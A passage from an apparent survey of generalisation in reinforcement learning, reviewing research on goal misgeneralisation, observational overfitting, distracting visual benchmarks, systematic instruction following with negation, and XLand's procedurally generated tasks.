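*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the best possible return in every maze is 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls at most 0.001 short of the best average return. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of that average, it can stop with this one. The paper proves that such a policy can always exist when informative levels, like the maze with the cheese elsewhere, are rare enough, but not that training will find it. Koch and colleagues' agents, for instance, improved greatly when only 2% of levels were informative.

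To remedy this, they propose choosing training levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is high. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is not. An adversary that selects high-regret levels will therefore keep placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible is also nearly optimal in any mixture of the available levels.

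In their gridworld experiments, ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too. These methods also need a generator that can produce the informative levels and a reward that is correct in them, so they could not have helped in the original CoinRun, where no seed moves the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information about the intended goal after training. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and built two candidate reward rules. It could then show a person an example of success under each rule and ask which was right. After further training with the chosen rule, it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued both rules without asking collected it in 65.42%.

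Their paper's title claims that the method solves goal misgeneralisation, which is too strong because the agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins. The method is also proprietary, and the result is not zero-shot, because the agent trained in the altered levels. But one answer from a person clearly helped, as we would expect if the problem was missing information.

### Which rule an agent picks

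When training fits more than one goal, the agent may still consistently prefer one of them. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, choosing colour over shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. Their agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. With no other object present, an agent could succeed by looking for red things, crosses or any object at all. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then had every agent choose between the objects in all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24. Some of these objects had colours or shapes absent from training.

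The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. Their predictions were right for about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, the opposite of what Koch and colleagues had found with their gem and star. Of the individual features, crosses had the most influence and black the least. A single pair of objects is therefore poor evidence of a general preference for colour or shape.

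Reversing the order of the two training stages could also significantly change which objects the agent preferred. A preference from the first stage often persisted after the second, even when the second object did not have the preferred feature. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent relied on it more and learned less about what was new in the second object. Two agents trained on the same two goals can therefore behave differently in a new maze, so the final training environment alone is not enough to predict which rule an agent will follow.

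## New appearance with the task unchanged

To test how far a policy depends on the look of its training levels, researchers can change only the observation function and keep the states, the effects of actions and the reward fixed. Recolouring the player in an Atari game is a small example. Moving CoinRun's coin, by contrast, changes the situations the agent faces.

This design also removes the worry that the test levels are harder. A given sequence of actions earns the same return whatever the scene looks like, so if the new appearance hides nothing, a lower return must come from how the policy responds to that appearance.

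### Features that track progress

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, began by rewarding agents for moving right through 47 training levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, then tested them on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agents' choices highlighted the timer and score in the corner. The timer has no effect on Sonic, but it shows roughly how far the agent has got in a level that plays out the same way each time. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points.

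Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average test score from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small image network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper IMPALA network. These gains are modest, perhaps because the agents could use other clues. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which scroll backwards as Sonic moves forwards.

Song and colleagues call this problem observational overfitting. Sonic is a poor place to measure it, because a new level has a new layout as well as a new background. They therefore built families of environments in which only the observations differ:

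φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the state and θ is the level number. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, like the player and monsters in a game. The function g_θ produces features whose meaning changes from level to level, like the background. The function h joins the two, in these experiments by placing them side by side.

The features f and g_θ both come from the same state. In the main versions, g_θ preserves enough information for an agent to play a single level perfectly without using f. An agent is therefore more likely to rely on g_θ than on a random background, which contains no information about the state. A policy that ignored g_θ would earn the same return in every level, so the generalisation gap measures reliance on g_θ.

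### Why gradient descent keeps the wrong weights

Song and colleagues analysed the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering, to see how this reliance arises. The next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, and the cost grows with the squares of the state and the action. In their simplest version, the agent acts once, its action is added to the state s, and the cost is half the square of the sum. The best action is therefore −s, which brings the state to zero.

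The argument is easiest to follow when the state is a single number. Suppose the agent receives two numbers. The first is s in every level, while the second is s in some levels and −s in others. The policy multiplies them by weights k₁ and k₂ and adds the results. In a training level where both numbers are s:

action = (k₁ + k₂)s

cost = ½(1 + k₁ + k₂)²s²

In this level, the cost is zero whenever the weights add up to −1. The weights (−1, 0) ignore the second number, so they work in every level. The weights (−0.5, −0.5) work equally well in this level, but in a level where the second number is −s, the two terms cancel and the agent does nothing.

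Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the cost. In the training level, the cost depends only on the sum of the weights, so both weights change by the same amount and their difference stays constant. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (−0.5, −0.5). Weights that start at (0.6, 0.2) end at (−0.3, −0.7), which puts most of the weight on the irrelevant number. Training reaches (−1, 0) only if k₁ starts exactly 1 below k₂.

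Adding a training level of the other kind solves the problem. The cost in that level depends on k₁ − k₂, so only the weights (−1, 0) do well in both levels, and gradient descent now finds them.

With more features, one extra level is not enough. If the state has 10 numbers and there are 1,000 irrelevant features, each level constrains the weights in at most 10 of 1,010 possible directions. Gradient descent leaves the starting weights untouched in all the others. Song and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting cost over all possible levels, which gives these values for this example:

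| Training levels | Cost if all weights start at zero | Extra cost from random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 74.75 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 50.00 |

A perfect policy would have a cost of 0, and one that does nothing would have a cost of 5. The last column assumes starting weights with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing that to 0.1 would cut the extra cost a hundredfold, so in this example shrinking the starting weights helps more than adding nine levels.

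Song and colleagues also ran experiments on the full problem, where the agent acts repeatedly. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features. Adding more linear layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can only compute what a single layer can. The improvement must therefore come from the way gradient descent changes the weights, an effect known as implicit regularisation. Penalising the weights attached to g_θ also reduces the gap, but this requires knowing in advance which features are irrelevant.

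### Experiments with neural networks

Song and colleagues next applied the construction to simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a jointed body swim. They trained small neural networks on 10 levels of each task. Test performance improved noticeably during training in the pole and swimming tasks but not in some others, so generalisation depends on the underlying task even when only the observations vary. Wider and deeper networks often generalised better, although the benefit depended on the type of network.

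To test image networks, they turned each state into an abstract picture, with one half generated by f and the other by g_θ. The small network generalised worst, IMPALA better and an enlarged IMPALA best, the same order as in CoinRun. The pictures contained no recognisable objects, so the larger networks' advantage does not depend on processing game graphics especially well.

They then hid the half that came from f. No single rule based on the remaining half could work in every level, so an agent could succeed in training only by memorising the levels. In the linear-quadratic task, the small network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and the enlarged IMPALA could not memorise even 2. The network with the most parameters was the worst at memorising, which may partly explain why it generalised best.

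Network size alone does not explain the results. Song and colleagues also trained much larger networks designed to recognise photographs on 100 CoinRun levels. On test levels, VGG-16 scored 3 out of 10 and Inception-ResNet-v2 scored 6.5, compared with 5.5 for an enlarged IMPALA.

### Block structure

A policy can ignore appearance only if the observation still reveals the state. The usual way to guarantee this is to assume block structure, which means that a state can produce many observations but each observation can come from only one state. The observations then fall into separate blocks, one for each state.

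Suppose a fully visible Fetch room can have any of 100 floor patterns. Each arrangement of the room then has 100 possible images, none of which it shares with another arrangement, so there is a function that recovers the arrangement from the image. A policy that uses this function can act the same way whatever the floor looks like. Each image must also correspond to the same arrangement in training and test. If the same image showed the ball on the left in training but on the right in the test, no policy that relied on the image alone could be right both times.

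Song and colleagues' construction has block structure, because f always reveals the state. Their agents still overfitted when trained on too few levels. Block structure lets an agent learn to ignore appearance, but only if the training levels vary enough to show which features it can ignore.

The reward also helps determine which visual changes affect only appearance. Repainting the floor of a Fetch room doesn't change the task, but if a red ball is painted blue, the agent should no longer pick it up when told to "fetch a red ball".

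### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, applied the same design to more realistic images. They took six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies and machines, and left the physics unchanged. Their benchmark can recolour the objects, play real videos in the background and move the camera. Each change can stay fixed for an episode or vary smoothly during it. When the background varies during an episode, the choice of video can still count as context, but the current frame has to be part of the state because it changes from step to step.

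They first trained agents on the ordinary images and introduced the changes only in the test. The best methods lost half their score at these settings:

| Change | Setting, from 0 to 1 | What the setting allows |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 | Each colour channel shifts by up to 60% of its range |
| Camera | 0.2 | The camera turns up to 18 degrees in each direction and moves up to 30% further away |
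| Background | Below 0.1 | A faint video shows through the normal background |

The table shows that even a small amount of new background disrupted these agents. It cannot show that camera changes are harder than colour changes in general, because the three scales have no common unit.

Next, the researchers included the changes in training too. This improved scores a lot for backgrounds and somewhat for cameras, but hardly at all for colours. Training on more videos improved performance with unseen videos only up to a point.

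Combining the changes lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest. On the easy setting with moving distractions, one of the best methods kept 80% of its normal score with camera changes, 97% with colour changes and 87% with new backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 68% with all three, but it kept only 42%. The agents had trained with all three changes together, so this is not a failure of systematicity.

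### Current results

The best average score that Stone and colleagues reported on that easy setting was 343 out of a maximum of 1,000, compared with 820 for the same method without distractions. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) report 701 at the same difficulty after the same 500,000 steps of experience, and they list 586 for CoRe, another method from 2021.

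Their method, VIBES, trains a network to compress everything the agent has observed so far into a short summary that only has to predict the next reward and the next summary. Many agents' predictive models learn to reconstruct the whole image, which uses up capacity on irrelevant detail. When the researchers made the same network reconstruct images instead, its average score fell to 417, although the difference was not statistically significant on two of the six tasks.

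VIBES is based on bisimulation, a way to find the blocks when they aren't given in advance. Two histories belong in the same group if every action leads to the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group. For example, two histories of a robot in the same pose belong together even if the background is a beach in one and a street in the other.

A model can satisfy this definition without discarding anything, by putting every history in its own group. VIBES relies on the limited capacity of its summary to discard information. The researchers tested it on a task where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. Histories with similar summaries often had different backgrounds but the same arm pose relative to the target. Some differed only by a rotation of the whole arrangement, which the agent can also ignore because it doesn't change the right movements.

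This kind of compression keeps only what matters for one reward, so the agent may have to learn a new summary if the reward changes.

The score of 701 comes from a test in which only the backgrounds were new, with four videos used for training and four others for testing. The colours and camera positions came from the same ranges as in training, so in the survey's terms the test combines new backgrounds with interpolation in colour and camera position.

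Other papers use the suite's name for a different test. *TaskSense* (2026) changes only the backgrounds and picks a random video frame at every step, so its scores are not comparable with those of Freed and colleagues.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) separates the changes more cleanly by training agents in the ordinary version of each task, then testing them on seven kinds of change one at a time, including new colours, backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. On six DeepMind Control tasks, the method averaged 778 across all these tests, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2, the algorithm it builds on.

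During training, VIGOR blends random photographs into half of the images in each batch. The agent's model must predict the same future from these images as from nearly unaltered ones. So although the test scenes are new, the agent has already been trained to ignore unrelated pictures. However, Park and colleagues report that unfamiliar camera rotations remain difficult.

### Why a moved camera is harder to classify

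The camera's position is part of the observation function, so moving it is formally observation variation, like changing a colour. However, a new camera angle changes where objects appear in the image, how large they look and which ones are hidden, while a new colour usually leaves every object in the same place.

Hiding part of the state can break the block structure. If an arm blocks the camera's view of a target, the same image could come from several states with the target in different places. The agent then needs memory, and the best policy for the original camera may no longer be best. Freed and colleagues note that moving cameras and backgrounds can obscure the state, which is one reason they group whole histories instead of single images. A colour change can cause the same problem in the special case where an object blends into the background.

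Moving the camera also changes what actions look like. Suppose an agent balances a pole on a cart that moves left and right. If the camera rolls by 90 degrees, pushing the cart moves it up or down in the image. The physics is the same, but for an agent that has learned how pushes move things across the screen, the dynamics have in effect changed. Researchers would call this observation variation if they describe the state by positions in the world, but could call it dynamics variation if they describe the state by positions in the image.

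### Coordinates, distances and what counts as new

The same ambiguity can arise without images. In Mesbah and Wu's *Before We Adapt*, predictive models trained in one room of a gridworld performed better in other rooms when the agent observed distances to obstacles than when it observed its coordinates. Mesbah and Wu also changed the room's location and layout separately.

In one pair of tests, they moved the whole room by two or three room widths and kept its layout. In another test, they left the room in place and rearranged the obstacles. What these changes amount to depends on what the agent observes:

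| Change | Agent that observes coordinates | Agent that observes distances |
|---|---|---|
| Room moves, layout stays | Every position along one axis is outside the trained range | Every observation is the same as in training |
| Obstacles move, room stays | Positions are familiar, but "forward" fails in different places | Obstacles straight ahead are visible, but a step can reveal unexpected ones to the side |

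Moving the room therefore does not test the agent given distances, which has not learned to ignore location because its observations never included location. Mesbah and Wu consider the combined observations closer to real ones, which mix information that stays useful in a new place with information that does not.

Rearranging the obstacles is harder for both agents. The agent with coordinates cannot observe where the new obstacles are, so the dynamics change relative to its observations, and its model can only repeat what it learned about each position. The agent with distances can detect when the way ahead is blocked, but the distances to its left and right after a step depend on obstacles it may not have detected yet.

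A model that receives both coordinates and distances might learn to discard the coordinates. Mesbah and Wu looked for this in TD-MPC, one of their two algorithms, which learns an internal code from the observations and makes its predictions in that code. They fitted simple formulas to read the agent's heading and its position within the room from the code. The formulas did not always work in other rooms, so learning an internal code had not by itself removed the dependence on location.

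All of these results concern prediction. The researchers put the agent in every valid position and direction, tried each action, and compared the model's prediction for the next step with what happened. They then divided the error by the model's average error in the training room. They did not measure how much reward the agents earned in the new rooms.

Prediction error can be a poor guide to return. Small errors can build up when an agent plans several steps ahead, while large errors may do no harm in places it has no reason to visit. An agent could even predict its distances to the walls perfectly and still earn little reward, because the reward in these rooms depends on its distance to a goal, which is not among the distances it predicts.

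## New instructions from known words in a simulated room

Unlike a new appearance, a new instruction changes a policy's task, even when the scene and the physics stay the same. This is reward variation, because a different outcome earns the reward. If every word is familiar and only the combination is new, the test measures systematicity.

Hill and colleagues ran a series of such tests on a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated 3D room. Earlier experiments, including SCAN, had found that networks behave systematically in some cases but not others, so Hill's group asked which conditions make the difference.

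### The room and the network

The room holds 3D models of everyday things, such as pencils, mugs and helicopters. The agent sees the room in the first person and has 26 actions, which let it walk, turn its head, grip an object, and spin, push or pull whatever it is holding. It drops the object as soon as it takes an action that does not include gripping. As visual aids, a white box appears around any object within reach, and a vertical line beneath a lifted object helps the agent place it.

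In the simplest tasks, the room contains two objects in random positions, and the instruction names one of them. For "Find a helicopter", the agent earns a reward when it comes within two metres of the helicopter and looks at it for five steps without lifting it. For "Lift a helicopter", the agent must hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. Choosing the wrong object ends the episode with no reward. A trained agent needs about 20 actions to find an object and about 50 to carry out the more complex instructions.

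The network has three parts. A convolutional network processes what the agent sees by scanning the image for small patterns. A recurrent network reads the instruction word by word. Their outputs go into a second recurrent network, which serves as the agent's memory and produces a probability for each action. Hill and colleagues deliberately used only standard components, none designed to promote systematicity. They trained the agent with the IMPALA algorithm.

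### Lifting and putting

For the lifting test, the researchers divided 43 objects into groups of 31 and 12. The agent learned to find all 43 but to lift only the 31. In the test, it lifted the other 12 with near-perfect accuracy. Eight of the 12 were vehicles, such as a bus and a rocket, and the 31 included no vehicles, so the agent could not have succeeded by copying what it did with a very similar object.

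In a second version, the agent lifted every object during training, but only when the instruction gave a colour, as in "lift a green object". It learned the objects' names from "find" instructions. The test was the same as before, and accuracy was again near-perfect. Here the agent had already handled the helicopter, so only the pairing of "lift" with "helicopter" was new.

The researchers also tested putting, which is more complicated. They added a bed, a tray and three smaller objects to the room, and gave instructions such as "put a pencil on the bed". The agent learned to lift all the small objects but to put only some of them on the bed or tray. It then followed instructions to put ten others there with over 90% accuracy. An agent that chose an object and a surface at random would be right about one time in six.

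By Hadley's standard, these tests show weak systematicity, because every word had already appeared in the same position during training. The agent's training included "helicopter" after "find" and "lift" before "pencil". It provided better evidence of how the agent's words combine than the SCAN network's training provided for "jump".

The physical task was also easier than the instructions suggest. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the movements for lifting an object in this room do not depend on its shape, and only slightly on its size. The agent had already practised finding all 43 objects, so once it found the one it was told to lift, it only had to add a movement that was almost the same for every object.

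The putting result is more informative because an object's shape matters somewhat when the agent carries it past the head of the bed. A real gripper might need different grips for a mug and a book, so a robot that can find a book and lift a mug may still be unable to lift the book.

### Negation

In Hill and colleagues' negation task, an agent told to find something that is not a box is in a room with a box and one other object, and it gets a reward only if it goes to the other object. The agent learned to find every object by name, but its training included "not" with only 6, 40 or 100 of them. The test used "not" with eight other objects, including a teddy and a cushion. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

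| Objects trained with "not" | Training accuracy | Accuracy with "not" and other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

After training with six objects, the agent did worse than guessing. When told to find something that was not a cushion, it was more likely to go to the cushion. An agent that ignored "not" would score 0, so this agent did not always go to the named object. For example, an agent would score 0.40 if it went to the named object in a fifth of the episodes and guessed in the rest.

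Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects. This rule works perfectly in training, but it gives "not" no meaning of its own, so an agent relying on it alone would have to guess when "not" came before a new word. The score below 0.50 suggests that the word "cushion" still drew the agent to the cushion, as it had whenever the instruction was "find a cushion".

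Accuracy rose with the number of objects, presumably because a general rule for "not" is easier to learn than 100 separate lists. The step from 6 to 40 is a clean comparison, since the larger set contains all six original objects. The set of 100 consists largely of different objects, many of them furniture, so the last improvement may be partly due to the kinds of object rather than their number.

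### Does negation need a hundred examples?

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aim to teach agents negation with only six objects. The agents move around gridworlds and receive instructions in a small formal language, where "wood ∼" means "reach something other than wood" and other symbols express alternatives and sequences.

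A separate program splits each long instruction into single tasks and passes them to the neural network one at a time, so the network never has to work out their order. The researchers also designed the language to make learning easier. For instance, they put the negation symbol after the object because agents trained on instructions in picture form learned better that way.

They used two environments. One is based on Minigrid and has a split like Hill's, in which agents learn to reach every object but train on negation with only some of them. The other is a simple crafting game inspired by *Minecraft*, where the instruction shows a picture of the object and the test objects never appear in training. With six training objects, the agents in the crafting game learned from 42 instructions, of which six were negated and 30 offered a choice between two objects.

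An agent might earn a high return by reaching objects quickly, without following instructions. León and colleagues therefore built test maps with two objects, one that earned a point and one that lost a point. Reliable instructions indicated the rewarding object, and deceptive instructions indicated the penalised one. An agent that follows instructions should score well with reliable instructions and badly with deceptive ones.

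The table gives the scores for negated instructions about objects that never appeared with negation in training. A random walker scores 1.

| Image network, trained on six objects | Crafting game: reliable | Crafting game: deceptive | Minigrid: reliable | Minigrid: deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Atari network | 3.82 | 3.81 | 2.83 | 0.44 |
| Residual network, as in Hill's agent | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.02 | 2.97 |
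| Network fitted to the grid | 2.20 | 0.44 | 2.01 | 0.41 |

Only the fitted network followed negated instructions in both environments. Its designers chose the size and spacing of its scanning windows so that its final output has one position for each square of the grid. The Atari network's windows happen to partly fit the squares in Minigrid, which was enough for it to follow negated instructions there.

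Ordinary test return would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order. On general test maps in the crafting game, the Atari network scored 2.87 and the fitted network 1.80, even though the Atari network ignored the instructions.

León and colleagues also propose an explanation for Hill's low scores. They trained the residual network on 20 objects in the crafting game until its performance stopped improving. It then scored 1.18 on reliable negated instructions and 1.61 on deceptive ones, so it tended to do the opposite of what the instructions asked. They also tested the version that had done best on separate validation objects, usually one from earlier in training. It scored 3.09 and 1.26, so it was following the instructions. On this account, the agent first learns what "not" does and later replaces that rule with memorised lists.

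This is good evidence that the number of examples an agent needs depends on when training stops. It does not prove that stopping early would have fixed Hill's agent, because nobody repeated the experiment in the 3D room. The residual network also failed with six objects even when León's group used validation. Six were enough only for networks whose windows fitted the squares, and Hill's room is not divided into squares.

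Negation is still a problem for much larger systems. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested three robot policies built on vision-language models pretrained on large collections of images and text. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement. After further training on positive instructions only, they succeeded on 1%, 3% and 15% of negated instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The second policy succeeded on 93% of positive instructions, so it could clearly handle the movements.

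Adding demonstrations of negated instructions raised the three success rates to 69%, 89% and 71%. This experiment differs from Hill's because the robot training had not included negation with any object. Li and colleagues also aimed to adapt the policies to a given set of negated instructions, so the higher rates do not show that the policies could apply "except" to an object they had not seen it used with.

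### What the environment contributes

Hill and colleagues suspected that networks had looked unsystematic in some earlier studies because their training environments were too simple. To test this, they gave the same kind of agent equivalent tasks in a 3D environment and in a grid seen from above.

The first task was to find an object by colour and shape. Training left out only 4 of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes, namely red and green hats and red and green ice lollies. Agents scored 0.97 on the omitted combinations in 3D and 0.91 in the grid. With five agents in each environment, this difference was not statistically significant.

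The researchers then made a harder version of the putting task, with ten objects and only a bed to put them on. Agents trained by putting three of the objects on the bed and were tested on the other seven.

| Environment | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view of the whole room | 0.40 |
| Grid, small view centred on the agent | 0.60 |
| Grid, large view centred on the agent | 0.64 |
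| 3D room | 0.63 |

Agents in the earlier experiment, which reported over 90%, had practised putting with many more objects, so the 0.63 is not comparable with that result. Within this experiment, moving from the fixed grid to the 3D room improved accuracy significantly, and centring the view accounts for most of the improvement.

Accuracy was about the same with the large view, which keeps everything visible wherever the agent stands, as with the small centred view, which hides part of the room. The benefit of centring therefore seems to come from the agent always appearing in the same place in the image, rather than from having to remember where things were. Mesbah and Wu's comparison of distances with coordinates also supported this explanation.

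However, the grid version tests more than the combination of words. When the agent picks up an object, the object covers the agent in the image. In lifting trials, the agent earned its reward just by stepping onto the object, so those trials gave it no practice at carrying the seven test objects. The test could therefore require the agent both to follow a new instruction and to recognise itself underneath an object it had never carried.

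When Hill and colleagues made the agent visible behind the object, accuracy did not improve (0.38, compared with 0.42 when the agent was hidden). But the combined image of agent and object was still new, and they suggest that three objects may be too few to learn to separate the two. The low score in the grid may therefore be partly a failure of vision. A centred view would make that problem easier, because the agent would always appear in the same place.

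### Moving around and reading instructions

A 3D environment also gives an agent many views of each object. To measure the effect, Hill and colleagues turned the task of finding an object by colour and shape into a classification problem. A classifier received one still image of two objects and had to predict whether the instruction referred to the left or the right one. It had the same network as the agent except for the final layer. The agent started from the same kind of view but could move, and it chose an object by bumping into it.

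On new combinations, the classifier scored 0.80 and the agent 1.00. The researchers conclude that varied views help a network learn colour and shape as separate properties. But the agent could also move closer during the test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied views on learning. The classifier scored only 0.95 on its training combinations, which suggests some objects were hard to identify from a distance. A fairer comparison would train one classifier on single images and another on many views, then test both on the same still images.

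The instructions might also have contributed, since they name colour and shape in separate words. Hill and colleagues tested this with a grid task that an agent can do without language. The grid contains four objects of one kind and four of another, and only one kind earns points. An agent without instructions has to guess first, but it can then tell from the reward which kind to collect. At best it scores 4 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, while an agent with instructions can always score 4.

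To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted only episodes where the agent's first choice was correct. Training used half the combinations of colour and shape, and the test used the other half. Both agents did much better than chance on the new combinations, and the difference between them became negligible with more training. Language was therefore not necessary for recombining colours and shapes, although the researchers call the result inconclusive. The experiment provides no evidence about verbs, because an agent without instructions could not know whether to find an object or lift it.

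### What the network contributes

Hill's agents all had nearly the same network, so the experiments could not show how much its design mattered. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2022), in *Agent, Do You See It Now?*, suggest that an image network suited to the environment may matter more than training a generic one. In their earlier experiments with the crafting game, they trained agents on 20 objects. An agent whose image network suited the environment but kept its random starting weights scored 2.25 with reliable negated instructions and 0.94 with deceptive ones. The agent with the fully trained Atari network scored 3.94 and 3.97, so it still ignored the instructions.

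Network design can improve results in ways other than matching the size of a grid's squares. In *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025) used BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions. They sorted the random seeds by instruction and reserved certain instructions for the test. In a level called Synth, for example, the agent never trained on "pick up the purple key", but its training could include "go to the purple key". This is the same kind of split as Hill's lifting test.

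They compared a standard network with a modular one. For each cell of the agent's view, the modular network selects one of several small networks to apply and one other cell to process alongside it. A memory that includes the instruction helps to choose the other cell.

On the reserved instructions in Synth, the standard network succeeded 28% of the time and the modular network 86%. Part of this difference arose because the standard network did worse in training, with an average return of about 0.46 compared with 0.73 for the modular one. A level called ActionObjDoor, which reserves pairs such as "red box" whatever the verb, gives a clearer comparison. The standard network averaged about 0.88 in training and 0.43 in the test, while the modular network averaged about 0.96 and 0.97. Each figure comes from only two training runs, but the differences are large.

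BabyAI shows the agent the cells around it from its own perspective and labels each object's type and colour directly, so the standard network did not have to learn to recognise objects. It still failed on many new combinations. An agent-centred view helped in Hill's grid, but it is evidently not enough on its own. BabyAI also has far fewer kinds of object than Hill's main experiments, which may have made the standard network's task harder.

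The examples an agent learns from also affect how well it generalises. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) modified BabyAI so that researchers can choose which combinations of colour and shape to withhold, instead of sorting seeds afterwards. They trained transformers to imitate recorded behaviour. The transformers generalised significantly better when the recordings included mistakes, corrections and written feedback on the agent's actions than when they showed only perfect solutions. This fits Hill's view that varied experience helps, although the feedback may account for much of the benefit.

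McCallum and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the same amount of data, and it did little better than chance on the compositional tests. Reinforcement learning usually needs much more experience than imitation, so this result shows that it uses data less efficiently, but doesn't show that it produces less systematic policies.

### Is it only interpolation?

Hill and colleagues write that their agent "in no way exhibits complete systematicity". It falls well short of the range an adult human would show and, unlike people, does not pick up new words quickly. They also do not explain why their training produces systematic behaviour, which was the question Fodor and Pylyshyn asked.

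Hill and colleagues accept that a sceptic can always describe the agent as only interpolating between its training examples. They decline to argue about the definition, which they connect to the philosophical problem of induction, but reply that the training and test instructions differ categorically. The agent never received the instruction "lift a helicopter" in training, however much it practised with the two words separately.

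That reply rules out memorised responses to whole instructions. The interpolation objection is also weaker than it sounds, because Kirk and colleagues themselves call this kind of test combinatorial interpolation. But we can infer little about a test's difficulty from a categorical difference between it and training. Neither "Lift a helicopter" nor "find something that is not a cushion" appeared in training. The agent was nearly perfect on the first kind of instruction but, after practising "not" with six objects, did worse than chance on the second.

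## Tasks never trained on: XLand games and language-model agents

Hill's agent could attempt a new task because its instruction, like Fetch's mission text, specified which object would earn the reward. Without such information, no single policy can do well in two rooms that look identical but have different rewards.

The form of this information limits which new goals a policy can generalise to. In *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (2026), agents in a gridworld had to reach an object of a given colour without touching the others. They received the colour as a row of six numbers, with 1 for the target colour and 0 for the rest. They trained on red, green, yellow and grey, and were tested on blue and purple. One network never improved on the test colours, while another got worse at them as training continued. The numbers for blue and purple were always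 0 during training, so neither network could learn what a 1 in those positions meant.

A code made of reusable parts avoids this problem, as long as every part occurs in training. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) used such a code to give agents an enormous range of goals.

### How XLand builds a task

Their environment, XLand, is a simulated 3D playground for up to three players, developed at DeepMind. Each task combines three things:

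- The world consists of the terrain, the objects, the lighting and the players' starting positions.
- The game gives each player a goal.
- The co-players are the other players, each with its own policy.

Goals consist of predicates, which are true or false statements about the current state. XLand has four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applying them to nine kinds of object, two players and five floor colours gives 212 predicates, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal has up to three options, each combining up to three predicates or their negations. For example, a player might have to hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube, or see an opponent who is not holding the black pyramid.

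The player earns one point for each step on which at least one option is completely true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so the maximum score is 900. About 200 predicates can form more than 10¹⁸ goals.

The agent sees the world in the first person and receives its own goal, but not the other players'. The goal encoding represents colours and shapes separately, so "hold the purple sphere" shares parts with "hold the purple cube". The policy does not receive the reward, so it has to infer from its observations whether it is succeeding.

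In the survey's terms, a new layout is state variation, new lighting is observation variation, and a new goal is reward variation. Co-players are part of the dynamics, as the opponent is in Pong. XLand's test tasks change all of these together, so we cannot tell from the overall score which change caused a failure.

### What counts as a new game

Stooke and colleagues rejected any training game or world that matched one in the test set. They counted two games as the same if swapping colours would turn one into the other, so an agent tested on a game with a purple sphere had never trained on the same game with a yellow one. The test set paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

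The matching rule compares whole games, including every player's goal. Since an agent sees only its own goal, a game can count as new even if the agent has already trained on that goal. In hide and seek, for instance, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the agent had already trained on this goal against opponents with goals other than hiding. Only the opponent's behaviour was new to the seeker, which is a change in dynamics, so the seeker's success is no evidence that it can pursue a new goal.

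When the agent's own goal is new, the test measures systematicity. The researchers withheld games and worlds but no predicates, so all the parts of a test goal were available in training. A stricter test would withhold a predicate too, such as "the black cube is near the yellow sphere", while training the agent on "near" with other pairs of objects.

Neither test would show whether an agent can pursue a new kind of goal. XLand's goal code cannot express "touch the white floor and then the grey floor", for example, because its predicates describe only the present moment. To receive this goal, an agent would need a richer code and training to learn what the new part of the code means.

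### What the XLand agents achieved

Returns are hard to compare across XLand tasks, because a player might be able to satisfy one goal for 800 steps and another for only 50. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each return by a reference score for the same goal. The reference score was the best that a mixture of previously trained agents could guarantee against the least favourable co-players in a fixed set.

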